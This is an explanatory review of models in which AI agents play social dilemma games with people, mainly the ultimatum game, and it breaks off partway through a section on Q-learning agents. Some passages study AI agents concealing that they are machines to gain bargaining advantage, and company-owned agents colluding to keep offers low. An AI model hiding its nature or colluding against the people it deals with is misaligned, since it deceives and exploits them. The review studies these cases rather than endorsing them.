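# AI agents that learn in social dilemmas: how they adapt to people, and how people adapt to them

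## Social dilemmas, offers and the ways an agent can adapt

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study these dilemmas through small games played for money or points, and some of the players are now AI agents. Some of these agents follow a fixed rule. Others change what they offer or contribute as they learn how the people or programs around them behave, and the people may then change how they treat the agents. Researchers call a population in which people and AI agents interact a hybrid population. They often study whether it develops a prosocial norm, meaning a fair or cooperative behaviour that most members follow and expect of others.

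The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) gives an example in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 2 each when both could have had 3.

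The public goods game is a social dilemma for a whole group. Each player may pay into a common pot, the organiser multiplies the pot by some factor, and everyone gets an equal share, whether or not they paid. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) writes a player's payoff as the multiplied pot divided by the number of players, minus that player's contribution. With four players and a factor of 2, each coin in the pot returns half a coin to the person who paid it, so paying loses half a coin whatever the others do. Yet if all four pay one coin, each comes out one coin ahead, and if nobody pays, nobody gains. CORE Econ's open economics textbook, in *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, treats the game as a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, and uses farmers who share an irrigation system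 as its example.

### The ultimatum game

Unlike the previous two games, the ultimatum game includes an offer, which is useful for studying fairness. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the receiver, accepts or refuses. If the receiver accepts, both take their shares; if not, both get nothing. They play only one round and cannot haggle. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment with the game in 1982.

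The selfish prediction comes from reasoning backwards. A receiver who cares only about money takes any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest coin and keeps the rest. But Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that this is one equilibrium among many. If receivers refuse everything under 40% and proposers offer exactly 40%, neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone, and the same is true of any other split. To predict the smallest coin, we must also assume that receivers never carry out a refusal that costs them money.

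People do refuse low offers. In Güth and Kocher's survey of three decades of experiments, average offers are around 40% to 50% of the sum, and an equal split is the most common offer. Receivers almost always accept offers of that size. They accept smaller offers less often, and the acceptance rate usually falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20%.

The last point depends a good deal on who is playing. CORE Econ reproduces results that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006 for groups of Kenyan farmers and American students. The table below gives the share of receivers who refused each offer and the percentage of the sum a proposer would keep on average, counting refusals as zero.

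| Offer | Farmers who refuse | Proposer keeps, among farmers | Students who refuse | Proposer keeps, among students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0 | 40% | 54 |
| 20% | 90% | 8 | 35% | 52 |
| 30% | 48% | 36 | 15% | 60 |
| 40% | 4% | 58 | 10% | 54 |
| 50% | 0% | 50 | 0% | 50 |

A proposer who cared only about money should have offered 40% to the farmers and 30% to the students, and these were the most common offers in the two groups. A generous offer is therefore weak evidence of a generous proposer, because the proposer may only be making a good guess about what receivers will accept. The table is also not a comparison of nations, since rural Missourians refused low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers, and almost every Missourian proposer offered half.

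Refusal also has to cost the proposer something. In another experiment that CORE Econ describes, two receivers competed for one offer, so if one refused, the proposer could still make a deal with the other. The average accepted offer fell from 43% of the sum to 26%.

### When a fair offer pays

A receiver's acceptance threshold is the smallest offer the receiver will accept. A strict receiver has a high threshold, and a lenient receiver has a low one. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the game to two offers and two thresholds, so the proposer's problem can be solved by hand.

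The sum is 1, and the proposer offers either 0.5 or 0.1. Strict receivers refuse the 0.1 and lenient ones take it. The share of receivers who are strict, x, is an example of a population state, which is the current mix of behaviours in a population.

Everyone accepts the high offer, so it always leaves the proposer with 0.5. The low offer leaves 0.9 when the receiver is lenient and nothing when the receiver is strict, which comes to 0.9(1 − x) on average. The high offer pays better when

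0.5 > 0.9(1 − x), that is, when x > 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

With 30% strict receivers the low offer earns 0.63 on average and beats the high one. With 60% it earns 0.36 and loses.

Suppose a selfish proposer knows x but knows nothing about the particular receiver it faces. Its best response (the action that earns it the most, given what the others do) is to offer everybody 0.1 when x is below 44% and 0.5 when x is above that. This proposer adapts, and in a strict population it looks fair, but it follows the prevailing norm rather than leading it. If 43% of receivers are strict, it keeps making low offers indefinitely, even though fair offers would earn it more if a few more receivers became strict.

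The receivers' earnings make the problem worse. When all offers are low, lenient receivers earn 0.1 and strict ones earn nothing, so receivers have a reason to become lenient. When all offers are high, both kinds earn 0.5, so receivers gain nothing by being strict. When half the proposers offer 0.5, a strict receiver averages 0.25 and a lenient one 0.30. A proposer that looks only at the average therefore pushes x further down when it is already low, but does not push it up when it is high.

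The receivers here face a social dilemma. No single receiver ever earns more by being strict, but a selfish proposer offers each of them 0.1 if all are lenient and has to offer 0.5 if all are strict. Güth and Kocher distinguish the ultimatum game from social dilemma games because it concerns how to divide a fixed sum and only a refusal wastes money. That is right for one proposer and one receiver, but in a population, strictness works much like a contribution to a public good, because the strict receiver bears the cost and every receiver gets the better offers.

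To lead such a population instead of responding to its average, a proposer could offer 0.5 at a loss for a while, or find out which receivers are strict and treat them differently.

### How people copy what earns more

So far we have taken x as given. To work out how x changes, we need a model of how people change their behaviour. This literature usually uses imitation dynamics, a model of social learning in which people tend to copy those who earn more. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, present it as the cultural interpretation of mathematics that biologists first used to model reproduction. Successful behaviour spreads through copying, without anyone having to analyse the game.

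In the standard version, one person looks at another from the same population, compares earnings, and copies the other's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × earnings gap)),

where the earnings gap is what the other person earns minus what the first person earns. Physicists know this expression as the Fermi function. The number β is the selection intensity, which governs how strongly a difference in earnings decides who copies whom.

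Suppose every receiver is lenient, so that a proposer who offers 0.5 keeps 0.5 and one who offers 0.1 keeps 0.9, a gap of 0.4. The generous proposer then has a 50% chance of copying the mean one at β = 0, 60% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 10. The mean proposer's chance of copying the generous one is 40% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 10. When selection intensity is low, people will therefore often take up behaviour that earns less. Because β multiplies the earnings, its meaning depends on their units. Splitting a sum of 10 at β = 1 gives the same probabilities as splitting a sum of 1 in the same proportions at β = 10.

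People may not actually learn this way. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, leaving up to 38% unexplained. They also cite newer experiments in which people often based their choices on what others did rather than on what others earned. The formula doesn't capture this because it includes only earnings. Still, it is simple, can be used in calculations, and covers everything from random copying to near-certain copying of the better earner.

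If people only ever copy, a behaviour that has died out cannot come back, so everyone in a finite population eventually ends up doing the same thing. Calculations usually start from the fixation probability, which is the chance that a behaviour that starts with one person takes over the whole population. If earnings made no difference, this would be one divided by the population size, so a lone cooperator among 19 defectors in the prisoner's dilemma above would take over 5% of the time. The formula that Traulsen and colleagues derive, with earnings added up over games against everyone else, gives a chance of about 0.4% when β = 0.01 and practically zero when β = 0.1.

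Modellers then add rare random switches in behaviour, so that no uniform state lasts for ever. The population stays in one state until somebody tries a different behaviour, which either dies out or takes over. Modellers can then work out the share of time spent in each state over a very long run. Suppose a lone mean proposer takes over a fair population 1% of the time, and a lone fair proposer takes over a mean population 3% of the time. If newcomers are equally frequent in both states, the population will be fair three quarters of the time. Papers in this field often report results in this form, which is easy to misread. The three quarters is a share of time rather than of people, and it doesn't show how long a change from one state to the other would take.

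The calculation assumes that spontaneous changes of strategy are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next appears. According to *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), the approximation also holds when changes are more frequent than that. How much more frequent matters, because people seem to change strategy often. For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Arne Traulsen, Dirk Semmann and colleagues had volunteers play a simple game on a grid. In a summary for a meeting of the German Physical Society, they reported that players changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume.

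### Agents that learn from rewards, and agents that work in words

An agent that uses reinforcement learning doesn't need to see what others earn. It tries an action, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. It occasionally tries a random action so that it can discover whether another action has become better. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent keeps updating its estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. If such an agent is the proposer and 30% of receivers are strict, its estimates will settle near 0.63 for the low offer and 0.5 for the high one after enough rounds. It will then mostly offer 0.1, without having been told about the 44% threshold. If x later rises above that threshold, the agent will be slow to switch to the high offer, because old results still affect its estimates. What the agent learns also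 depends a good deal on what information the designer includes in the "situation". Zheng and colleagues note that many early studies gave the agent only its own previous action, which is too little information for it to learn much about its surroundings.

A language-model agent has learned from a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing, and it plays a game by reading a description of it and answering in words. It can make a sensible offer in the first round, before it has received any rewards, because the text it learned from contains a lot of bargaining and talk about fairness. The drawback is that its choices, like people's, can also depend on how the game is worded. In a classic experiment recounted by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, more participants cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community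 Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game". Han and colleagues find that such framing often shifts language models' choices in the same direction as people's, though the models can choose each action at rates far from human ones. So a language model may change its offer because of the other player's conduct or because of the prompt's phrasing.

### Three kinds of adaptation

The word "adaptive" has at least three meanings in this literature. Song and colleagues use it for a proposer that offers 0.5 to receivers it expects to be strict and 0.1 to the rest. This proposer follows a state-dependent rule, meaning that its offer changes with the situation but the rule does not change with experience. At the end of the paper, they suggest that future research study agents that do learn and that adjust their offers to the state of the human population.

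When an agent learns during play, its rule itself changes with experience. Researchers can distinguish this from a state-dependent rule by raising the share of strict receivers in the population from 30% to 60%, then returning it to 30%. An agent with a state-dependent rule will again offer exactly what it offered at the start, while a learning agent may offer something else because of the refusals it has experienced.

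The remaining kind of adaptation takes place between games. A company may retrain its model on people's feedback, or users may drop one model for another that treats them better. Han and colleagues describe both as a selection process in which human preferences shape the behaviour of machines. Even if an agent does not adapt at all while it plays, later versions of it may behave very differently within a year.

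Language models are harder to classify in this way. Han and colleagues write that such models can learn from interactions and adjust their behaviour to new observations. This can happen through changes to the model's internal parameters or to the text in its prompt. During a game the parameters normally stay fixed while the prompt's record of past rounds grows, so the model's answer to the same offer may well differ after ten refusals. One can call that learning or a fixed rule with a very long input. The label matters less than knowing whether the text or the parameters changed, because a change in the text disappears when the conversation ends.

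How an agent adapts affects what people gain by refusing its offers. If the agent follows a state-dependent rule that uses only the average, a receiver who refuses loses money and has almost no other effect. If the agent learns during play, refusing may bring a better offer in the next round. If the refusal becomes training data, the benefit may come months later and go to strangers.

Any agent of this sort raises three questions. The first is what it responds to, which could be a population average, one person's record, its own earnings or the words of a prompt. The second is whether behaviour settles on a fair or cooperative norm, or on the low offer that everybody has learned to accept. The third is how people and agents change each other. Researchers call this co-evolution when two populations change and each change alters the pressures on the other. To observe it, a study has to let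 both sides change. A model that holds the agents fixed while the people imitate, or an experiment that trains an agent against a fixed set of human responses, shows how only one side adapts.

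## Two models of AI proposers that predict what each person will accept

A selfish proposer that knows only the share of strict receivers offers everybody 0.1 until that share passes 44%. It would earn more if it could tell which receivers are strict. Two teams have modelled AI proposers that can do this, in populations where people learn by imitation. In both models the AI proposers follow a state-dependent rule, so only the people adapt.

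### Setting an example, or changing what pays

Both models build on research into agents with fixed behaviour. *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) studied a group version of the ultimatum game, in which one proposer makes an offer to several receivers and the offer stands if enough of them accept. The researchers first asked 400 people online how they would play. People offered more when a refusal was more likely to block the deal. In groups of ten, the average offer was 26.5% of the sum when one acceptance was enough, and 35.4% when all nine receivers had to accept.

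The team then built an imitation model with 100 players, in which an offer needed five acceptances to pass. Without any fixed agents, almost everybody made low offers and accepted them. When ten of the 100 players were agents that always made high offers and refused low ones, more than 80% of the population behaved that way in the long run. Santos and colleagues give two reasons. Other players can copy the agents, and the agents' refusals make low offers less profitable. Because every agent did both, it is hard to tell how much each effect mattered.

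Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, compared two kinds of agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. "Samaritan" agents cooperate with everybody. "Discriminatory" agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so they must know in advance what the other player will do.

Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Someone who meets a Samaritan earns 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so Samaritans give people a cooperator to copy but no incentive to cooperate. Someone who meets a Discriminatory agent earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. But this agent always does what the person it meets does, so nobody picks up a new behaviour by copying it.

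For a very large population, the equations of Booker and colleagues give the share of agents above which everybody ends up cooperating. With these payoffs, that share is 1 − exp(−β) for Samaritans, where β is the selection intensity, and the cost divided by the benefit for Discriminatory agents, whatever β is.

| Selection intensity β | Samaritan agents needed | Discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|
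| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

A few good examples are enough if people pay little attention to earnings, but if they pay a lot of attention, examples hardly help and the agents have to make cooperation profitable. Calculations for 100 people showed the same pattern. One fixed agent may even be enough if people also judge each other's reputations. In a model by Pires and Santos (2025), limited contact with a single agent helped people recognise when a refusal to cooperate was justified, and cooperation rose.

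### Why strict receivers do more than generous proposers

Song and colleagues applied the Samaritan and Discriminatory designs to the ultimatum game and split the players into two populations. A hundred people are always proposers and another hundred are always receivers, much as some people hire and others apply for jobs. AI agents can join either side. Everybody plays with everybody on the other side, but people copy only players on their own side, including the AI agents. The offers and thresholds are 0.5 and 0.1, as in the earlier example.

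A high offer still earns the proposer 0.5, but the AI receivers are all strict, so a low offer now earns on average

0.9 × (number of lenient people) / (100 + number of AI receivers).

A Samaritan proposer offers 0.5 to everyone. This raises the earnings of strict and lenient receivers by the same amount, so it gives nobody a reason to become strict. It sets an example for human proposers, but people who follow it lose money as long as receivers are lenient.

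A Samaritan receiver refuses every low offer, which reduces what mean proposers earn and gives human receivers a strict example to copy. The example matters most once the human proposers have become generous, because strict and lenient receivers then both earn 0.5 and earnings no longer affect who copies whom. Without AI agents, strictness would spread from one receiver to the other 99 in 1% of cases, and leniency would spread equally often. A single AI receiver raises the chance for strictness to about 19% and lowers the chance for leniency to about 0.2%, because people can copy the agent but the agent never copies them.

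This is a large effect for one agent among a hundred people, and it depends on the assumption that people copy a machine as readily as they copy each other. Without that assumption, AI receivers would still make low offers less profitable, but it would take many more than one to have a large effect.

The results follow this logic. At β = 0.1, one AI receiver is enough to make both human populations fair, while one AI proposer makes the human proposers fair but only some of the human receivers strict. At β = 1, even 14 AI proposers produce only generous proposers and lenient receivers. At β = 100, generous AI proposers alone have no effect, but about 58 AI receivers produce full fairness.

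The figure of 58 AI receivers is hard to reconcile with the payoffs. With 58 AI receivers and all the people lenient, a low offer still earns 0.57 and a high one 0.50. At β = 100, a proposer who makes low offers would then copy one who makes high offers less than once in a thousand comparisons. A low offer earns less than a high one only when there are more than 80 AI receivers. Song and colleagues also report that at β = 100 the two kinds of agent can replace each other one for one, so that 20 AI receivers and 38 AI proposers have the same effect as 58 AI receivers. But with 20 AI receivers and lenient people, a low offer earns 0.75. The ranking of the two designs makes sense given the payoffs, but the exact numbers need checking.

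### A proposer that knows who is strict

The Discriminatory proposer in this model always predicts each receiver's threshold correctly. It offers 0.5 to strict receivers and 0.1 to lenient ones. Song and colleagues describe the low offers as a kind of sanction on receivers who accept too little.

A selfish proposer with the same information would make the same offers. With a strict receiver, it can keep 0.5 or get nothing, so it offers 0.5. With a lenient one, it can keep 0.9 or 0.5, so it offers 0.1. These offers therefore require no concern for fairness, and a company that wanted only to maximise its profit on each deal would build the same agent.

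Yet this behaviour can make a population fair. Compared with a lenient receiver, a strict one gains 0.4 from every Discriminatory agent and loses 0.1 from every human proposer who makes low offers. Being strict pays when

0.4 × (number of Discriminatory agents) > 0.1 × (number of mean human proposers),

which requires more than one agent for every four mean people. If all 100 human proposers are mean, it takes more than 25 agents. Receivers then have a reason to become strict, and once they have, low offers earn nothing and the human proposers have to become generous too.

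Song and colleagues report that about eight Discriminatory proposers are enough at β = 100, which also looks too low. With eight agents and 100 mean people, a strict receiver earns 0.04 on average and a lenient one 0.10. The strict receiver would earn more only after more than two thirds of the human proposers had become generous. Still, the 25 Discriminatory proposers that the payoffs require are far fewer than the 80 strict AI receivers needed to make low offers unprofitable. The payoffs therefore support the claim that fewer Discriminatory proposers than strict receivers are needed when people care a lot about earnings.

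The idea that fairness can depend on what proposers know about receivers predates the model by Song and colleagues. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) simulated 100 players who could sometimes find out which offers a receiver had accepted before. Without this information, offers and acceptance thresholds fell almost to zero. As more players learned about each deal, both rose towards half of the sum. Refusing a low offer cost the receiver money at the time but earned a reputation that brought better offers later. Every player in that simulation could use such information, whereas Song and colleagues give it only to AI agents and find that a minority of these agents can be enough to produce fairness.

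Nowak and colleagues also point out that if proposers know everything and receivers can demand any amount, the receiver is effectively making the offer, and thresholds rise until proposers hand over nearly the whole sum. They rule this out by assuming that nobody demands more as a receiver than they would keep as a proposer. In the newer model, nobody can demand more than 0.5, so the problem cannot arise. A real agent that always paid people the least they would accept might need a similar limit.

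### When a selfish agent would stop discriminating

Selfishness and the Discriminatory rule lead to the same offers only if the predictions are perfect. If the agent is unsure, it should offer 0.5 when it thinks a particular receiver is more than 44% likely to be strict. This is the same threshold as for the population average.

Suppose the agent classifies both strict and lenient people correctly 80% of the time. If one receiver in ten is strict, only 31% of the people it labels strict really are, so it still offers 0.1 to everyone with that label. Its predictions affect its offers only when between 17% and 76% of receivers are strict. Below that range it offers everyone 0.1, and above it, 0.5.

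This matters because, in the model, strictness has to start with one person. When only one receiver in a hundred is strict, a selfish agent would need to be right nearly 99% of the time before it made a high offer to someone it predicted to be strict. With a less accurate predictor, a selfish agent may help keep a partly strict population strict, but it doesn't reward the first strict receivers. An agent programmed to always follow its predictions would reward many of them, but it would also overpay lenient people.

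A selfish agent with foresight could also abandon the rule. When all receivers are lenient, a Discriminatory agent keeps 0.9 of each deal. Once receivers have learned from its offers to be strict, it keeps 0.5. A single agent among a hundred proposers can do little to prevent this. But a company that owned 30 of them could offer 0.1 to everybody, including the occasional strict receiver. Receivers would then never gain by being strict, and the company would go on keeping 0.9. Han and colleagues note that models of hybrid populations usually treat AI agents as independent, although real ones may act together on behalf of the companies that own them. In this game, acting together could let selfish agents prevent the fairness they might otherwise spread.

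### How robust the results are

Song and colleagues repeated their calculations with high offers from 0.4 to 0.6, low offers from 0.1 to 0.3, four values of β and different numbers of agents. With Samaritans, the populations were fully fair almost all the time in about 88% of the settings and mostly unfair in about 10%. With Discriminatory proposers, they were fully fair almost all the time in about 50% of the settings.

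The two sets of settings differ, so this doesn't show that Samaritans are more reliable. The Samaritan calculations combine up to 100 generous proposers with up to 100 strict receivers, and 95% of the settings include at least five strict AI receivers. The other calculations have only Discriminatory proposers. They are more comparable to the Samaritan settings without strict AI receivers, where the populations spent only about 30% of the time in full fairness on average. The 50% average may also understate how well Discriminatory agents can do, since the average time spent in full fairness passes 90% with a fairly small number of them.

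When the high offer is larger, Samaritans succeed less often because human proposers give up more by being fair, but Discriminatory agents succeed more often because the wider gap between their two offers rewards strict receivers. With offers of 0.4 and 0.3, the gap is so small that, among 100 mean proposers, it would take more than 300 Discriminatory agents, instead of 25, for strict receivers to earn more than receivers who accept low offers. Both designs do better when the low offer is very low.

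Song and colleagues list several limits of their model. Everybody in it meets everybody else, whereas real people deal mostly with those in their own networks. The Discriminatory agents never misjudge anyone. The model also leaves out the cost of building and running the agents, which could reduce overall welfare even if fairness improves. None of the agents learn, so the team proposes learning agents as a next step, using reinforcement learning or large language models. It expects that people and agents might then develop more sophisticated prosocial behaviour together.

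This is a reasonable next step, but learning could undo the result. The fixed agents push people towards fairness because they keep rewarding strictness even though it lowers their income. A learning agent might learn to stop doing this because it would earn more.

### Agents that infer an exact threshold

The second model is older and in some ways more general. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) let people offer and demand any share of the sum. Each person makes the same offer, p, to everyone and has one acceptance threshold, q. They play both roles, mostly with other people and sometimes with AI agents, and at first they don't know which is which. They copy people who earn more and occasionally try a slightly different p or q.

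The agents do two things. As proposers, they estimate each person's threshold and offer exactly that amount, so a person who demands more gets more. As receivers, they accept higher proposals more often. The probability that they accept a proposal p is

f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(p − c))),

where c is the proposal they accept half the time and θ determines how sharply acceptance rises around it. With c = 0.25 and θ = 8, they accept 40% of proposals of 0.20 and 60% of proposals of 0.30. With θ = 51 they accept 7% and 93%.

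Write m for the share of a person's encounters that are with AI. To see where the population ends up, suppose that everybody offers and demands the same amount, r. Lowering your offer is a bad idea, because other people would all refuse it. Raising your threshold means refusing everybody else's offers, and lowering it means getting less from the machines. That leaves raising your offer. In encounters with people this simply costs money, since they would have accepted the old offer. In encounters with machines it gives away slightly more of each deal but gets more deals accepted. Raising the offer pays as long as

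m × [(1 − r) f′(r) − f(r)] > 1 − m,

where f′(r) is the rate at which the acceptance probability rises with the offer. The person who raises the offer earns more, others copy them, and thresholds follow because the machines pay more to those who demand more. The climb stops where the two sides are equal, which gives the condition for a fair outcome in the paper:

(1 − r) f′(r) = f(r) + (1 − m)/m.

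When c = 0.25, the θ needed to hold people at r = 0.25 depends on the share of encounters that are with AI. At this r, f is 0.5 and f′ is θ/4. If a tenth of encounters are with AI (m = 0.1), the right-hand side is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, so θ must be about 51, which is also close to the lowest value at which any fair outcome exists for that m. If half of them are, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and θ = 8 is enough. A small minority of machines can therefore support the norm only if they accept almost nothing just below 0.25 and almost everything just above it.

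A norm of 0.25 is only loosely "fair", since the proposer still keeps three quarters. The norm depends largely on the machines' value of c. Keeping people at an equal split would require c = 0.5, and θ would have to be 76 if machines took part in a tenth of encounters, or 12 if they took part in half.

The condition doesn't depend on how accurate the machines' estimates are. If a machine sometimes guesses a person's threshold too low, the person refuses and gets nothing that time, but demanding more still earns them more on average. So this mechanism can work despite a good deal of error of that kind, as long as the machine keeps offering what it estimates instead of what would be most profitable.

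### No effect, and an unintended effect

The machines may also have no effect. If people offer and demand almost nothing, a slightly higher offer costs money with other people and the machines still refuse it. Offers then stay near zero, just as they would without any machines. Cimpeanu and Stewart show that the machines are sure to break up this outcome only if

m > 1 / (f′(0) − f(0) + 1).

With c = 0.25 and θ = 8, that means 58% of encounters. With θ = 51, it means more than 99.9%, because machines this choosy treat an offer of 0.01 no better than an offer of zero. Choosiness lets a few machines keep a population fair, but it also prevents them from making an unfair population fair in small steps, so the outcome depends heavily on where people start.

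In the remaining outcome, people demand more than they offer, so they refuse all of each other's offers and earn only from encounters with machines. Thresholds then rise as far as they can, because the machines pay whatever people demand and people have no deals with each other left to lose. Offers settle at the level that earns the most from machines, where (1 − p) f′(p) = f(p). This level does not depend on the share of encounters that are with AI.

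Cimpeanu and Stewart describe these people as fair to machines and selfish towards each other. In the model, though, these people make everybody the same offer, which machines accept and other people refuse.

The following table, calculated from the model's payoff formulas, shows what this means when c = 0.25, θ = 51 and a tenth of encounters are with AI. It assumes that the machines estimate thresholds perfectly and that nobody can demand more than 0.5. The last column gives a person's average total earnings from playing each role once, so two people who always reach a deal would average 1 each.

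| Outcome | People offer | People demand | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Fair to machines, selfish to people | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

In the last outcome, people lose nearly everything they could have earned from each other. This is much worse than what would have happened without the machines, though nobody designed them to cause it.

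Cimpeanu and Stewart simulated 100 people from about 10,000 combinations of starting offer and threshold to find out how likely each outcome was. All three outcomes were common, and which one occurred depended on the starting point in complicated ways. When they raised c from 0.25 to 0.5, the last outcome disappeared, because the machines then required offers as high as anything people could demand, and so nobody still offered less than others would accept.

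Real people might not stay stuck in this way, because they can try larger changes or talk to each other. The simulated people changed their offers and thresholds by only 0.005 at a time, which is too small a change to turn an offer of 0.32 into a deal with someone who demands 0.5. A person who jumped to offering 0.5 would earn about 0.43 more on average, and one who cut their threshold to 0.32 would earn about 0.27 more. Still, machines that give people whatever they demand may well make those people harder for everyone else to deal with.

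### When people know they face a machine

So far, the people in this model have not known which of their partners were machines. In experiments, people often cooperate less with machines. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes this as a general tendency, but *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports it for Americans and not for people in Japan.

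Cimpeanu and Stewart let people raise or lower both their offer and their threshold by some percentage when they know they face a machine. They also assume that a machine may learn more about people's thresholds if it reveals that it is a machine. The machine's earnings change in proportion to how often it reveals itself, so its best policy towards a given person is either always to reveal itself or always to hide.

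Suppose a person offers 0.4 and demands 0.4, and a machine that hides what it is makes an acceptable offer 80% of the time. If revealing itself raises this to 82% and the person behaves as before, the machine gains a little. If the person also demands 4% more from a known machine, the gain disappears. But if the person offers known machines 10% more, the machine clearly gains by revealing itself, because it gets a larger share and also accepts more of the person's proposals.

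Better technology does not necessarily make honesty more attractive. A machine that already estimates people's thresholds almost perfectly learns very little by revealing that it is a machine, so its choice depends mainly on how people feel about machines. Cimpeanu and Stewart find that honesty benefits the machine in a wide range of cases, provided it improves the machine's estimates and people don't change their behaviour too much.

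They find fewer opportunities for honesty in a repeated game where players pay a cost to help each other and a person walks away if their share of the joint earnings is too small. They measured how often a randomly chosen strategy that reacts only to the previous round would give the person enough while leaving the machine at least half. If helping is worth one and a half times its cost and people demand 40%, about one strategy in 10,000 does both. Revealing that the player is a machine usually makes such strategies rarer, unless people respond by accepting a smaller share or by making cooperation more productive.

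Knowing who is a machine also affects whom people copy. In *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), the published version of the Samaritan and Discriminatory study, Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues found more cooperation when people who could recognise an AI ignored its earnings. With Samaritans, this happens because they cooperate with everybody, including defectors who exploit them, so they often earn less than the people around them. Someone who looks at their earnings will conclude that they are a bad example to follow, while someone who looks only at their behaviour may still copy it.

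## Q-learning agents bargaining with each other

In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two Q-learning agents play the ultimatum game with each other many times, taking turns as proposer and receiver. The AI proposers in the last two models had a fixed rule and a good estimate of what each person would accept. These agents have neither and learn only from what they earn.

The sum is 1, and the proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. The receiver picks an acceptance threshold from the same three numbers without seeing the offer. A receiver with a threshold of 0.3 is lenient here, and one with a threshold of 0.5 is strict.

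### How the agents learn

Each agent keeps one table of estimates for each role. A table has nine rows, one for every combination of offer and threshold in the previous round, and three columns, one for each choice. The agent looks up the row for the last round and picks the choice with the highest estimate, except that 1% of the time it picks at random. Afterwards it changes the estimate it has just used:

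new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (earnings + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, determines how much weight an agent gives the latest round relative to earlier rounds, and the discount factor, δ, determines how much weight it gives future earnings relative to present ones.

Zheng and colleagues use α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9 for most of their results. Suppose that in the current situation a proposer's estimate is 5.00 for the low offer and 4.97 for offering half, and that its best estimate in the next situation will be 5.00 whatever happens. It makes the low offer. If the receiver accepts, the proposer earns 0.7 and its estimate for the low offer rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.9 × 5) = 5.02. If the receiver refuses, the proposer earns nothing and the estimate falls to 4.95. Offering half now has the higher estimate, so the proposer will normally offer half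 the next time it is in this situation. With α = 0.9, the same refusal would have cut the estimate to 4.55.

The nine situations record only this pair's last moves, so the agent responds to its one partner rather than to the state of a wider population. It also sees more of that partner than a real proposer would, because it sees the partner's threshold after every round. When somebody accepts half, a real proposer usually can't tell whether 0.3 would have been enough.

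### When half becomes the norm

Zheng and colleagues measured each pair's behaviour after 100 million rounds. When agents forget slowly (small α) and give future rewards a lot of weight (large δ), most pairs end up with offers of half and strict receivers. Forgetful agents (large α) and short-sighted ones (small δ) mostly end up with low offers and lenient receivers. Offers of 0.8 almost disappear, except among proposers who are both forgetful and short-sighted.

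δ matters so much because it determines how many times a receiver can refuse a low offer and still gain from holding out. The results hardly change when the roles are fixed, so the calculation can assume an agent that is always the receiver. Accepting 0.3 for ever is worth 0.3/(1 − δ), and refusing k times and then getting 0.5 for ever is worth δᵏ × 0.5/(1 − δ). Refusing is therefore worthwhile if δᵏ is greater than 0.6. At δ = 0.1, even one refusal leaves the receiver worse off, while at δ = 0.9 it can refuse up to four times and still gain. One refusal breaks even at δ = 0.6, and in a simulation with that δ and α = 0.12, the fair and the low outcome were about equally common.

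The same calculation helps explain why the size of the low offer matters. The table shows how many times a receiver can refuse without losing out overall when δ = 0.9, alongside the simulated results.

| Low offer | Refusals worth making to get half | Fair choices in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | up to 15 | nearly all |
| 0.25 | up to 6 | about 80% |
| 0.45 | 1, which only breaks even | about half |

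These percentages are averages over 100 pairs. A pair rarely leaves the outcome it has settled on, so 80% means that roughly 80 of the pairs became fair, not that every pair is fair 80% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues compare these results with human behaviour, since receivers are strict about 80% of the time when the low offer is below 20%. The resemblance is looser than it sounds, because people in one experiment refuse some offers and accept others, while each pair of agents has only one low offer. The curve therefore compares agents that learned in different games.

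### How a strict receiver wins or gives up

Learning goes through two phases. In the first, the agents learn to reach deals. Receivers stop demanding 0.8 because proposers often offer less, and proposers stop offering 0.8 because they can keep more by offering less. Low offers to strict receivers also disappear because they always fail. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every deal succeeds, and three combinations remain: an offer of half to a strict receiver, an offer of half to a lenient receiver, and a low offer to a lenient receiver.

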